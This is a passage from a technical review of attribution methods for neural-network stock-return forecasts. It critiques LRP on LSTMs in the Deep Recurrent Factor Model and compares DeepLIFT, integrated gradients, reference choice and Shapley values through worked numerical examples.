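Nakagawa, Ito and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Recurrent Factor Model*, applied the 2017 rule to return forecasts. They used the TOPIX500, an index of large and mid-sized Japanese companies, and the same 16 descriptors, five factors and five quarterly dates as the Deep Factor Model. Their LSTM processes the dates both forward and backward, with 16 hidden units for each direction.

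As before, they refitted every model monthly on the latest 60 months and formed long-short portfolios from the top and bottom fifths of stocks. The test ran from April 2007 to March 2015. The comparison models were a fully connected network with one to five hidden layers, a linear regression, a random forest and support vector regression. They list each network twice, once as trained and once after what they call linearisation by LRP.

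| Model | Mean absolute error, points | Root mean squared error, points | Annual return | Annual volatility | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 7.49 | 9.83 | 13.20% | 15.01% | 0.88 |
| LSTM with LRP | 7.65 | 9.91 | 15.18% | 11.60% | 1.31 |
| Fully connected | 7.57 | 9.91 | 11.23% | 14.90% | 0.75 |
| Fully connected with LRP | 7.67 | 10.00 | 11.33% | 14.77% | 0.77 |
| Linear regression | 8.03 | 10.53 | 6.02% | 13.31% | 0.45 |
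| Support vector regression | 8.50 | 10.91 | 6.63% | 17.52% | 0.38 |
| Random forest | 8.23 | 10.79 | 5.44% | 11.69% | 0.47 |

Nakagawa and colleagues again conclude that the relationship between factors and returns is nonlinear, and add that it changes over time. Their evidence for the change is that the LSTM predicts better than the fully connected network, but its root mean squared error is less than 1% lower. The fully connected network also received data from all five dates. An LSTM reuses the same weights at every date, which may make it easier to fit on 60 months of data even if the relationship is constant. As in the earlier study, the linear regression had no penalty on large coefficients, so the networks' lead over it is hard to interpret.

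### An explanation that outperforms its model

The second row of the table is odd. If the relevances added up to the LSTM's forecast, the LSTM with LRP would produce the same forecasts, errors and portfolio. Instead, its errors are slightly larger and its Sharpe ratio is much higher, mostly because of lower volatility. So the two models must have ranked the stocks differently.

Nakagawa and colleagues attribute the loss of accuracy to the LRP approximation but don't spell out how they calculated the second forecast. A likely explanation, though only an inference, lies in a setting they report, "bias factor = 0.0". In the formula from Arras and colleagues, neuron j passes to each of its N inputs i

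Rᵢ←ⱼ = (zᵢwᵢⱼ + (ε·sign(zⱼ) + δ·bⱼ)/N) / (zⱼ + ε·sign(zⱼ)) · Rⱼ

where bⱼ is the bias, ε a small stabiliser and δ the bias factor. With δ = 1, the inputs share the bias's relevance equally and the total is conserved. With δ = 0, the bias keeps its relevance. If the second forecast is the sum of the input relevances, it therefore leaves out everything that the biases contributed.

A bias in the output layer could not have changed the portfolio, because it takes the same amount from every stock in a given month. A bias inside the LSTM can, since the gates scale it differently for each stock. Take a signal with a bias of 0.5 and, for simplicity, no activation function:

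| Stock | From inputs | Bias | Gate | Forecast | Sum of input relevances |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.80% | 0.40% |
| B | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75% | 0.50% |

The LSTM ranks A above B, but the summed relevances rank B above A, so the sum is in effect a second forecasting model. If this inference is right, the Sharpe ratio of 1.31 belongs to the second model, and the relevances do not add up to the LSTM forecasts, which had a ratio of 0.88. A manager could trade on the summed relevances, which would then add up to the trading signal by construction, but should not present them as a full account of the LSTM's forecasts.

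Another possible cause is that the two rows come from separate training runs with different random starting points. Rerunning the calculation on a single trained LSTM with δ = 1 would test this, because the relevances, including any that reach the network's starting state, would then have to add up to its forecast.

The higher Sharpe ratio may also be partly luck. Over 96 months, an annual Sharpe ratio has a standard error of about 0.35. The gap of 0.43 would be nearly three times its standard error if the two portfolios' returns had a correlation of 0.9, but little more than one times if the correlation were 0.5. The study does not report the correlation. For the fully connected network, LRP also increased the errors but left the Sharpe ratio almost unchanged, so LRP did not consistently improve portfolios.

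### Relevances and coefficients

Nakagawa and colleagues write the linearised forecast as a sum of exposures, each multiplied by a coefficient β, and interpret β as a factor return. Their text appears to treat β as the relevance, but a relevance already includes the exposure, so relevances can add up to a forecast without further multiplication. The coefficient β is the relevance divided by the exposure.

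In the small network used earlier, the stock with a 2.5% forecast had a value score of 2 and a value relevance of 3.0 points. Dividing the relevance by the score gives a coefficient of 1.5 points per unit of exposure. Using 3.0 as the coefficient would count the exposure twice and attribute 6.0 points to value, more than twice the forecast.

The choice of δ also affects the coefficients. With δ = 1, an input of zero still receives a share of the bias's relevance, so dividing its relevance by the exposure gives an infinite coefficient. Setting δ = 0 keeps the coefficients usable, apart from a tiny effect of the stabiliser, but the relevances no longer add up to the forecast.

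Even a correctly calculated β differs from the factor return in a linear model. A linear model has one return to the value factor for all stocks in a month, whereas LRP produces a separate β for each stock, as Nakagawa and colleagues point out. Each β describes how the network treated that stock and is not the return on any portfolio.

### The order of the factors

For the top fifth of stocks in March 2015, value ranked first among the factors, followed by size, quality, risk and momentum. Value and size accounted for more than half of the total, which is more than they would if all descriptors contributed equally, since they supply only 6 of the 16 (38%). Nakagawa and colleagues consider the order realistic, again citing value's stronger record in Japan.

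The linear regression and the fully connected network ranked the factors in almost the same order as the LSTM. This agreement is somewhat reassuring, but it means that the factor shares don't show what the LSTM does differently from a linear model. The large share for size is puzzling, because size received little relevance in the Deep Factor Model only eleven months later. The two studies used different stocks and networks, and neither reports whether the inputs were standardised.

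For their claim about market regimes, García-García and colleagues cite a name and year that match the Deep Recurrent Factor Model, but its factor shares also cover only a single month.

### From gates to attention

Transformers, the networks behind large language models, can also process time series. For each date, a transformer calculates attention weights, which determine how much information it takes from each date in the series. It then multiplies each date's vector, called a value, by that date's weight and adds up the results. The attention weights depend on the inputs, so they raise the same question as gates.

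Like the 2017 rule, *XAI for Transformers* (2022) holds the attention weights fixed and passes all the relevance to the values. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) gives half to the values and half to the weights. Suppose the weights are 0.75 for February and 0.25 for November, and the values are 2 and −1, so the output is 1.25. With fixed weights, February's value gets 1.5 and November's gets −0.25. AttnLRP halves these to 0.75 and −0.125 and gives the same amounts to the two attention weights.

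The relevance of the weights must then pass through the softmax, the function that turns raw scores into positive weights that add up to 1. AttnLRP assigns to score i

Rᵢ = xᵢ · (rᵢ − sᵢ · Σr)

where xᵢ is the score, sᵢ its attention weight, rᵢ the relevance of that weight, and Σr the total over all the weights. In the example the weights have a total relevance of 0.625, but only 0.31 reaches the scores. The rest stays in a hidden bias, because a softmax gives positive weights even when every score is zero. Achtibat and colleagues accept this loss, since earlier attempts to enforce conservation made the calculation unstable. For a return forecast, it means that the input relevances would again add up to something other than the forecast.

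It is unclear whether splitting the relevance, as AttnLRP does, is better than holding the attention weights fixed. Achtibat and colleagues removed words from film reviews in order of relevance and found that AttnLRP separated important from unimportant words better, scoring 2.50 against 1.72 for fixed weights. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compared relevances with the effect of removing one word at a time. On short reviews, the correlation was 0.52 with fixed weights and 0.22 with AttnLRP. On longer reviews, the two correlations were almost equal.

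You et al. also show that AttnLRP's relevances depend on the order of multiplication. For 2 × 3 × 4 = 24, multiplying the first two numbers first gives relevances of 6, 6 and 12, while starting with the last two gives 12, 6 and 6. In a simplified attention network, changing only this order left the outputs identical, but the two sets of relevances had a correlation of just 0.79. Two programmers could therefore implement the same return model and report different factor shares.

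*Revisiting LRP* identifies another way that relevance is lost. Transformers need positional encodings, which are extra numbers that represent the order of the inputs, and existing LRP methods ignore the relevance that belongs to them. In a return forecaster, the lost relevance would be the part of the forecast that depends on when a figure was recorded.

### General-purpose LRP and the missing tests on returns

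Each new architecture has so far required its own LRP code. *Always Keep Your Promises* (Lee and Millan Arias, 2025) aims to remove this requirement with DynamicLRP, which defines rules for 47 basic operations, such as addition and matrix multiplication, instead of for whole layers. Deep-learning software already records these operations to calculate gradients, and DynamicLRP works backward through that record. If an intermediate number is missing, it postpones the division until it can reconstruct the number from earlier operations. Its rules covered 99.92% of the operations in 15 models for text, images and sound.

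None of the 15 is an LSTM, and the list of supported operations includes neither tanh nor the sigmoid function that produces the gates. Adding them should be easy, because LRP usually passes relevance through an activation function unchanged. Choosing a rule for the gates is harder, because a record of basic operations shows a gate only as one of two factors in a multiplication. The 2017 rule would need a way to tell which factor is the gate.

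How relevance is divided among added terms is a greater concern for return forecasts. Lee and Millan Arias describe a rule that divides it in proportion to each term's absolute size. If contributions of +2.00% and −1.95% add up to a forecast of 0.05%, both terms get about +0.025%, and the explanation doesn't show that one of them lowered the forecast.

No published study appears to have tested AttnLRP or DynamicLRP on stock return forecasts. The papers that introduced these methods test them on language and image models. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) comes closer by applying a version of AttnLRP to transformers that forecast time series. But it measures each input's overall influence by averaging the absolute values of its relevance, which discards the sign of the relevance and does not explain individual forecasts.

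A better test could be modelled on one from biology. In *Attribution-Based Diagnostics for Single-Cell Foundation Models*, Rezaei Jafari, Lazard and colleagues (2026) simulated 128 genes with known effects on one another and trained a transformer-based model to predict what happens when one gene is altered. They then compared the model's LRP relevances with the true effects. Their conclusions depended strongly on the baseline and on which known effects they used for comparison. A financial version could simulate returns in which volatility controls the effect of momentum, and then check whether LRP assigns any relevance to volatility.

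## Explaining the difference from a reference forecast with DeepLIFT and integrated gradients

LRP measures every input from zero, even when a stock whose inputs are all zero is a poor comparison. DeepLIFT and integrated gradients let the analyst choose the comparison, called the reference or baseline. Both methods assign each input a share of the difference between the network's forecast for the stock and its forecast for the reference.

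### DeepLIFT's multipliers

Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, set out the method. The analyst runs the network once for the stock and once for the reference, and records every neuron's activation both times. The backward pass then works with the differences between the two runs, using a multiplier for each step:

multiplier = contribution to the change in the output / change in the input

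A multiplier is like a slope measured over the whole distance from the reference to the stock instead of at a single point. In a weighted sum, each input's multiplier is its weight. For an activation function, the Rescale rule sets the multiplier to the change in the function's output divided by the change in its input. The analyst combines multipliers as the chain rule combines slopes, by multiplying them along each path through the network and adding the products.

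In the small network used earlier, h1 = ReLU(V + M − 1), h2 = ReLU(V − M) and the forecast is h1 + 0.5·h2. The example stock has V = 2 and M = 1, and the reference is the average stock, which has V = 0 and M = 0.

1. At the reference, the sum in h1 is −1 and the sum in h2 is 0. Both neurons are silent and the reference forecast is 0%.
2. From the reference to the stock, the sum in h1 rises by 3, from −1 to 2, but its activation rises by only 2. Its multiplier is 2/3. In h2 both the sum and the activation rise from 0 to 1, so the multiplier is 1.
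3. Value has a multiplier of 2/3 through h1 and 0.5 through h2, or 1.17 in total. The value score rises by 2, so value gets 2.33.
4. Momentum has a multiplier of 2/3 through h1 and −0.5 through h2, or 0.17 in total. The momentum score rises by 1, so momentum gets 0.17.

The two attributions add up to 2.5, the full difference between the forecasts. The biases receive no attribution because each bias enters both sums and cancels in the difference. They still affect the result, because the bias of −1 keeps h1 at zero for the first third of the rise in its sum.

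A ReLU's multiplier lies between 0 and 1, so DeepLIFT avoids the huge relevances that LRP can produce when it leaves out the bias. In the earlier example, where LRP assigned +42.0 points to value and −41.0 to momentum, the neuron's activation is 1.00 at a reference of zero and 1.05 at the actual input. DeepLIFT assigns +2.00 to value and −1.95 to momentum, which add up to the difference of 0.05.

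### Saturated and silent neurons

An input can have a large effect on a forecast even where the slope is zero. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) illustrates this with the function 1 − ReLU(1 − x). If x is a momentum score, the forecast rises with momentum until the score reaches 1 and then stays at 1%. For a stock with a score of 2, the slope is zero, so gradient × input assigns nothing to momentum. The basic LRP rule also assigns nothing to momentum and assigns the whole forecast to the bias. Yet the forecast would be 0% if the stock had average momentum, a score of 0.

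The hidden neuron, ReLU(1 − x), is inactive for this stock but active at the reference. As momentum rises from 0 to 2, the neuron's sum falls from 1 to −1 and its activation falls from 1 to 0, so its multiplier is 0.5. The weights into and out of the neuron are both −1, so momentum's multiplier is also 0.5. Multiplying this by the change of 2 attributes the full 1.0 point to momentum.

Shrikumar and colleagues describe a similar case with two inputs, either of which is enough to saturate the output. Suppose earnings yield and book-to-market ratio, two measures of how cheap a stock is, both have scores of 1, and the forecast in percent is 1 − ReLU(1 − the sum of the scores). The forecast is 1%, and setting either score to zero leaves it unchanged, so an analyst who changed the inputs one at a time would conclude that neither mattered. DeepLIFT attributes 0.5 percentage points to each.

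Using differences also removes sudden jumps in attribution. If the forecast is ReLU(V − 1), a stock with V = 0.99 has a forecast of zero, and gradient × input attributes nothing to value. At V = 1.01 the forecast is only 0.01%, but gradient × input attributes 1.01 to value and −1.00 to the bias, while DeepLIFT attributes 0.01 to value. A monthly report based on gradient × input would therefore show value's attribution rising by about one percentage point when the forecast had barely changed.

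### Inputs that cancel

The Rescale rule can still overlook an input when a neuron receives both positive and negative contributions. Suppose the network's forecast is the smaller of the value score V and the momentum score M, so it is high only for stocks that are both cheap and rising. A network can calculate this as V − ReLU(V − M). For the stock with V = 2 and M = 1, the forecast is 1%, and the Rescale rule assigns all of it to momentum.

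Shrikumar and colleagues consider this misleading, since both inputs are relevant. Their RevealCancel rule separates the positive and negative changes entering a neuron. It measures the effect of each on the activation, once before the other has entered and once after, and averages the two results. In this example, value adds 2 to the hidden neuron if it enters first and 1 if it enters second, an average of 1.5. Momentum subtracts 0 if it enters first and 1 if it enters second, an average of 0.5. The forecast is V minus the neuron's activation, so value's contribution is 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 and momentum's is also 0.5.

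Integrated gradients, like the Rescale rule, attributes the whole difference to the smaller score. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between this answer and an equal split somewhat subjective, which seems right. A small increase in momentum would raise this stock's forecast, but a small increase in value would not, so a client who asks what is holding the forecast back should hear only about momentum. A client who asks which inputs the forecast depends on should hear about both.

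"Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences", which introduced DeepLIFT, tested the rules on simulated DNA, where the short sequences that determined the label were known. When the label required two sequences together, the Rescale rule and integrated gradients sometimes missed one of them. Using RevealCancel in the fully connected layer corrected this, but using it in every layer produced noisier scores, because it can give credit to weak inputs that never activate a neuron. Return data are full of weak inputs, so this could matter more for stocks than it did for DNA. For the stock with the 2.5% forecast, RevealCancel attributes 2.08 percentage points to value and 0.42 to momentum, compared with 2.33 and 0.17 under the Rescale rule.

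### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients also accounts for the whole distance from the reference, but it uses ordinary slopes. Sundararajan and colleagues draw a straight line from the reference x′ to the input x, average the slope along it, and multiply by the change in the input:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ [∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ] dα

Here F is the network, i identifies the input, and α runs from 0 at the reference to 1 at the stock. The line from the reference (0, 0) to the stock with V = 2 and M = 1 passes through the points (2α, α). Neuron h2 is active along the whole line, while h1 becomes active when 3α exceeds 1, a third of the way along.

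| Part of the line | Slope in value | Slope in momentum |
|---|---|---|
| First third | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Last two thirds | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Average | 1.17 | 0.17 |

Multiplying the averages by the changes of 2 and 1 gives value 2.33 and momentum 0.17, the same as DeepLIFT.

With a real network, the analyst replaces the integral with an average over evenly spaced points. Ten points in this example give 2.40 and 0.20, which add up to 2.60 instead of 2.50. With a hundred points, the sum is 2.51. Sundararajan and colleagues find that 20 to 300 points usually bring the sum within 5% of the true difference, and recommend checking the sum and adding points if the gap is too large. For return forecasts, it seems better to set the tolerance in percentage points. When a stock's forecast is only 0.02 points above the reference forecast, a 5% tolerance is far stricter than necessary.

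The straight line from the reference to the input is also a choice. Changing value first and momentum second would attribute 2.0 to value and 0.5 to momentum, while the opposite order would attribute 2.5 to value and zero to momentum. All three paths satisfy completeness. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that the straight line is the only single path that always gives equal attributions to two inputs that have identical roles in the function and equal values at both ends of the path. Shapley values average the attributions over the different orders.

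The line may also pass through combinations of inputs that no company has. For example, the network is extrapolating halfway between a small, indebted bank and a large software company with no debt, but its slopes there count as much as those near real stocks.

Integrated gradients is linear, which means that the attributions for a weighted sum of networks are the weighted sum of their attributions. An analyst could therefore explain each of Peng and Wang's ten networks separately, using the same reference, and average the ten explanations.

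### When the two methods agree

With one hidden layer and a linear output, integrated gradients and the Rescale rule give the same attributions. As the inputs move in a straight line from their reference values to their final values, the sum going into each hidden neuron changes at a constant rate. The average slope of the activation along this path is therefore the change in the activation divided by the change in the sum, which is DeepLIFT's multiplier.

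In the example with a reference of (0, 0), both methods also give 2.33 and 0.17, the same as the version of LRP that leaves out the bias. That version divides a neuron's activation among its inputs, while DeepLIFT divides the change in activation from the reference in the same proportions. The activation and the change are equal when the neuron's activation is zero at the reference, as it is for h1 and h2. They differ for a neuron with a positive bias, which is already active when its inputs are zero.

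With more layers, the sum going into a later neuron can fall and then rise on the way to the stock, and DeepLIFT sees only the endpoints. Sundararajan and colleagues construct two networks that show the effect. With value and momentum as the inputs, they are:

Network A: forecast = ReLU(ReLU(V) − ReLU(M) − 1)

Network B: forecast = ReLU(ReLU(V − 1) − ReLU(M))

The two networks produce the same forecast for every possible stock. For a stock with V = 3 and M = 1, it is 1%. With a reference of (0, 0), the attributions to value and momentum are:

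| Method | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 1.5 and −0.5 | 1.5 and −0.5 |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale rule | 1.5 and −0.5 | 2.0 and −1.0 |
| LRP, bias left out | 1.5 and −0.5 | 2.0 and −1.0 |
| LRP, bias counted | 3.0 and −1.0 | 3.0 and −1.0 |

In network B, the sum going into the last neuron starts at 0, falls to −1/3 and then rises to 1. The neuron is active for only half of the line, but DeepLIFT compares only the start and end values, 0 and 1, and gives it a multiplier of 1. LRP with the bias counted passes the test because it equals gradient × input in a ReLU network, and the gradient depends only on the function. It assigns −1.0 to the bias in both networks.

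Networks that compute the same function should get the same attributions, a requirement Sundararajan and colleagues call implementation invariance. They point out that training can arrive at either set of weights, depending on the random starting point. Two networks rarely agree exactly, but the ten in an ensemble may produce very similar forecasts with different weights. Some of the disagreement among their DeepLIFT attributions could then come from the weights alone.

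*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* finds that in trained image and text models, DeepLIFT usually approximates integrated gradients well and needs only a single backward pass. The exception is the LSTM, whose gates multiply signals. The version of DeepLIFT that the paper analyses gives each factor of a product credit for the whole product. If a gate and a signal are both zero at the reference and together produce a forecast of 1.0%, their attributions add up to 2.0%.

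Integrated gradients seems safer than DeepLIFT for most return models. DeepLIFT's main advantage is speed, which matters for large image models but hardly at all for a network with 161 inputs.

### Which reference?

For images, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a reference with an output near zero and no signal, such as a black picture. Zero is an equally natural reference for some sums of money. In an example from *Towards better understanding*, investments of $100,000 and $1,000 grow by factors of 1.05 and 10, so they contribute $105,000 and $10,000 to the final capital compared with investing nothing. But a value score of zero does not mean that a company has no valuation. Geiger, Wagner and colleagues (2025) raise a related concern about medical data, where all-zero inputs often stand in for missing information.

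Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022), in *Carefully choose the baseline*, argue that dividing a regression output among its inputs is ill-defined without a chosen reference, even for a linear model. The familiar attribution, weight times input, is the special case of weight times the difference between the input and its reference value in which the reference is zero. In their view, explanations with different references answer different questions of the form "why this output, as opposed to that one?"

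They demonstrate this with a network that estimates global temperature, with natural variability removed, from a map of one year's temperatures. For a simulated map of 2022, the network's output was 15.4°C. With an input of all zeros as the reference, the attributions had to add up to about 15.4 degrees and were concentrated in the tropics and mid-latitudes. With the average for 1850 to 1880 as the reference, they had to add up to 1.3 degrees, and the Himalayas, which had mattered little before, became one of the most important regions. The choice of method mattered far less in this case, since integrated gradients and Deep SHAP, a relative of DeepLIFT, gave almost identical maps whenever they used the same reference.

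The same is true of the stock with the 2.5% forecast. Every row of the table below uses the same network and stock. Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT give the same attributions in each row.

| Reference | V | M | Reference forecast | Value | Momentum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average stock | 0 | 0 | 0.00% | +2.33 | +0.17 |
| Zero on a scale that starts two standard deviations below average | −2 | −2 | 0.00% | +3.14 | −0.64 |
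| Typical company in a sector that has risen strongly | 0 | 2 | 1.00% | +2.33 | −0.83 |
| The same stock last month | 2.5 | 0 | 2.75% | −0.75 | +0.50 |

An all-zero reference is the same as the universe average if the inputs are standardised. If the inputs are ranks from 0 to 1, it represents a company that is at once the smallest, the least volatile and the least indebted, with the worst past return. The attributions then explain why the forecast differs from that of a company that is not a sensible comparison.

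Using the **universe average** as the reference explains why the forecast differs from that of a stock with average characteristics. It is a reasonable default for a manager who picks stocks from the whole market. In Mamalakis and colleagues' terms, it highlights the inputs whose deviation from average matters for the forecast.

Using sector peers as the reference explains why the network forecasts a higher return for this company than for others in its industry, which suits a manager who must keep sector weights close to an index. Momentum's contribution changes from +0.17 to −0.83 because the stock has less momentum than its peers, though more momentum would still raise its forecast. A client who reads "momentum −0.83" without seeing the reference could easily conclude that the network lowers its forecasts for rising stocks.

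In the second row of the table, momentum's attribution is negative for a different reason. The stock has more momentum than the reference, but the average slope along the line is negative because h1 is inactive for most of it. A useful report would therefore show the reference's scores and forecast next to the attributions.

Using last month's inputs as the reference explains why a forecast has changed. In the example, the share price has risen since last month, so the stock has gained momentum but is less cheap. Value contributes −0.75 points and momentum +0.50, so the forecast has fallen by 0.25 points. Value's contribution is negative because the stock is less cheap than it was last month, even though it is still much cheaper than average.

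This comparison also helps with gated networks. In the earlier LSTM example, LRP assigned no relevance to volatility, although a fall in volatility had raised the forecast from 1.0% to 3.0%. Integrated gradients, with last month's inputs as the reference, assigns the entire 2.0-percentage-point rise to volatility because it is the only input that changed.

If the manager has refitted the network since last month, the change in the published forecast also reflects the refit. The attributions then explain only the difference between the new network's forecasts for the two sets of inputs. The analyst can show the effect of refitting on a separate line by running last month's inputs through both networks.

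Instead of one reference, the analyst can use many real stocks, calculate the attributions against each, and average the results. With integrated gradients, this is called expected gradients. The averaged attributions add up to the difference between the stock's forecast and the average forecast of the reference stocks. Although the references are real companies, the points on the lines between them and the stock being explained may not correspond to real companies.

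The three other stocks from the first example make a small reference group:

| Reference stock (V, M) | Reference forecast | Value | Momentum |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 2.0% | +1.25 | −0.75 |
| (1, −1) | 1.0% | +1.17 | +0.33 |
| (−1, 0) | 0.0% | +2.25 | +0.25 |
| Average | 1.0% | +1.56 | −0.06 |

Momentum's average attribution of −0.06 makes momentum look unimportant, but it combines one large negative attribution with two smaller positive ones. Reporting the range as well would show this.

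### References in a study of factor returns

*Integrated Gradients in Finance*, a 2025 student poster by Chen and Chen at Columbia University, tests several references on 738 months of US returns from 1963 to 2024. Chen and Chen trained a convolutional network, which looks for patterns among neighbouring inputs, and a transformer to predict the return of a single portfolio, the highest of ten in a standard sort. The inputs were the five Fama–French factors: the market's excess return and the returns of portfolios based on size, value, profitability and investment. Because the inputs are factor returns rather than descriptors of companies, the study does not explain how a network ranks stocks.

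Chen and Chen calculated integrated gradients with six references: zero, the mean, a random month from the training data, the lowest observed value of each factor, the highest observed value of each factor, and an artificial extreme. They divided the months into three market regimes in two ways and compared the attributions across regimes. Changing the reference could reverse the sign of a factor's attribution or change the factor's rank.

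The most stable reference depended on the network. For the transformer, it was the lowest observed values, which gave each factor the same direction in every regime. For the convolutional network, zero, the mean and the random month were more reliable, while the lowest and highest values produced more sign changes and larger swings. Chen and Chen conclude that the choice of reference must account for the model and the regime, and report that averaging over several reasonable references improved stability.

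This is thin evidence for a general rule. The poster covers one target portfolio, relies largely on heatmaps to assess stability, and does not include the networks' prediction accuracy. It also doesn't specify whether the factor returns came from the month before the predicted return or from the same month. If they came from the same month, the networks were describing returns rather than forecasting them.

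The stability of the lowest-value reference may be partly arithmetic. Every observed factor return is at or above its minimum, so the difference from the reference is never negative and the attribution always takes the sign of the average slope. Suppose a linear model multiplies the market return by 0.1 and the worst month in the data was −20%. For market returns of +1% and −1%, the attributions are +2.1 and +1.9 relative to the minimum, but +0.1 and −0.1 relative to zero. The first pair looks more stable because 2.0 of each attribution comes from the gap between zero and the worst month. This also explains why Chen and Chen found a positive bias with the lowest values and a negative one with the highest, at least for factors with positive slopes.

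### Averaging over stocks with a neutral forecast

In a nonlinear network, the average of all stocks' inputs need not produce the average forecast, so using it as the reference may not explain why a forecast is above average. The three reference stocks above have average scores of V = 0.33 and M = 0.33. A stock with those scores activates neither hidden neuron, so its forecast is 0%, while the average of the three forecasts is 1.0%. With the average input as the reference, the contributions would add up to 2.5 percentage points, although the forecast is only 1.5 points above average.

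*A Canonical Background Distribution for Shapley Attribution* (Hentschel, 2026) proposes choosing the reference by its forecast. The neutral forecast is the average forecast over all observations, and the references are real observations with forecasts close to that average. The paper develops this idea for Shapley values, and a companion paper by Hentschel applies it to integrated gradients.

The procedure sorts the observations by forecast and selects a fixed-size window of those nearest the neutral level. It then shifts the window up or down until the average forecast inside it is as close to neutral as possible. The procedure uses no random sampling, so two analysts with the same model, data and window size get the same references.

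Averaging is necessary because very different stocks can have the same forecast. In the small network, a stock with scores of (1, −1) and one with scores of (0, 2) both have a forecast of 1.0%. As references for the stock with the 2.5% forecast, they lead to opposite conclusions about momentum:

| Neutral reference (V, M) | Value | Momentum |
|---|---|---|
| (1, −1) | +1.17 | +0.33 |
| (0, 2) | +2.33 | −0.83 |
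| Average | +1.75 | −0.25 |

All three rows add up to 1.5, so a neutral forecast sets the total to be explained but not how that total is divided among the inputs. The division depends on which kinds of neutral stocks are common in the data.

Using all stocks as references would also fix the total, since their average forecast is neutral by definition. Hentschel objects that this group mixes stocks with forecasts far above and far below the average, so comparing against it answers a different question. Whether that is a drawback depends on the client. A client who asks "Why is this stock above the market's average forecast?" could reasonably want a comparison with every stock, including those with extreme forecasts.

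Hentschel also allows the neutral level to be a decision threshold, which may be more useful for portfolios. A fund that buys the top tenth of stocks could use companies with forecasts near the cutoff as references. The attributions would then explain why a stock made it into the portfolio.

Return forecasts should suit the method, because many stocks have forecasts near the average. If 5,000 forecasts follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.6 points, about 130 lie within 0.02 points of the average. Fewer lie near the cutoff for the top tenth, so the window there would have to be wider. Hentschel's examples are a synthetic regression and handwritten digits, and we don't yet know how much the neutral group for stocks changes from month to month.

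### Is stability a reason to prefer a reference?

Chen and Chen treat the most stable reference as the most reliable one, but a reference can produce stable attributions without being informative. If the reference is the stock itself, every attribution is zero in every month, which is stable but explains nothing. A very distant reference, such as the worst month on record, can also produce stable attributions because its distance from the stock dominates them. Stability is still desirable, because a client will lose confidence in a report whose explanations change for no reason.

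The result also depends on how the analyst defines stability. *Explainable Graph Neural Networks for Interbank Contagion Surveillance* (2026) measured how consistent attributions were when several fraud-detection models were retrained from different random starting points. The LSTM's attributions were the most consistent, although they were reported as unstable in an earlier version of the study, which used a different explanation method and a different definition of stability.

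Another approach is to score references by how well the resulting attributions identify the inputs that matter. Tran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Weighted Average Gradients for Feature Attribution*, object that expected gradients gives good and bad references equal weight. For each reference, they mask inputs in order of attributed importance, starting with the highest, and count how many they must mask to reduce the output to a given fraction of its original value. References that require fewer masked inputs get more weight. They report improvements of 10% to 35% over expected gradients on their main measures.

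This method suits classifiers better than return models. A classifier outputs a positive score, so halving it has a clear meaning. A return forecast may be 0.05% or negative, and masking an input could move it in either direction. Masking also involves choosing a reference, because it sets inputs to zero or some other neutral value. The weights also change the comparison. If a client asks for a comparison with sector peers, and the method gives most of the weight to three of the forty peers, the attributions no longer describe the difference from the sector.

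For return forecasts, it makes more sense to choose the reference to fit the client's question and check stability afterwards. If the reference is the stock's sector peers, for example, the analyst could draw several random halves of the sector and recalculate the attributions against each. If momentum's attribution is negative against one half and positive against another, the analyst should report that its contribution depends on which peers the stock is compared with.

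## Computing Shapley values for return forecasts

Integrated gradients moves all the inputs together from their reference values to the stock's values. The Shapley method instead switches the inputs one at a time and averages each input's effect on the forecast over every possible order. Lloyd Shapley proposed the method in 1953 to divide a group's gains among its members.

### The formula and its axioms

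Take the stock with V = 2 and M = 1 again, with the average stock (0, 0) as the reference. The calculation needs four forecasts:

| Inputs taken from the stock | V | M | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0.0% |
| Value only | 2 | 0 | 2.0% |
| Momentum only | 0 | 1 | 0.0% |
| Both | 2 | 1 | 2.5% |

If value switches first, it adds 2.0 points and momentum then adds 0.5. If momentum switches first, it adds nothing and value then adds 2.5. The averages are 2.25 for value and 0.25 for momentum, which add up to 2.5.

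With more inputs, the same step occurs in many orders, so the formula groups the orders by which inputs have already switched:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S and i) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of inputs, S is a set of inputs that excludes input i, and v(S) is the forecast with the inputs in S at the stock's values and the others at the reference. The sum runs over every such S. The fraction is the share of input orderings in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. If the inputs are value, momentum and size, value's step gets a weight of 1/3 when value comes first, 1/6 when only momentum precedes it, 1/6 when only size does, and 1/3 when it comes last.

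Shapley proved that this is the only formula that satisfies four axioms:

- Efficiency: the attributions add up to the forecast minus the reference forecast, which is completeness under another name.
- Symmetry: two inputs get the same attribution if they always add the same amount, whichever other inputs have switched.
- Dummy: an input that never changes the forecast gets zero.
- Linearity: the attributions for a sum of models are the sums of the attributions for each model.

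*Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (2019) argues that an explanation without the first three properties would be odd or inconsistent. *Feature Importance* (2023) is more sceptical. It points out that the axioms were meant for players in a game, and questions what a Shapley value of 7.2 means. The unit is clear for return forecasts, but the objection still partly applies, because momentum's 0.25 points is not the effect of any single change. Setting this stock's momentum to zero lowers its forecast by 0.5 points, while giving the average stock a momentum score of 1 does not change its forecast.

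The proof also takes v as given, but a network has no built-in definition of its forecast when an input is missing. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, list several definitions that give very different attributions, and conclude that the uniqueness result means little by itself. They call the version with a single reference Baseline Shapley and prove a separate uniqueness result for it, which requires two more axioms. First, changing an input's unit or zero point must not change its attribution, as long as the reference changes with it. Second, if the forecast never falls when an input rises, raising that input must never lower its attribution.

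### Why the path methods give a different answer

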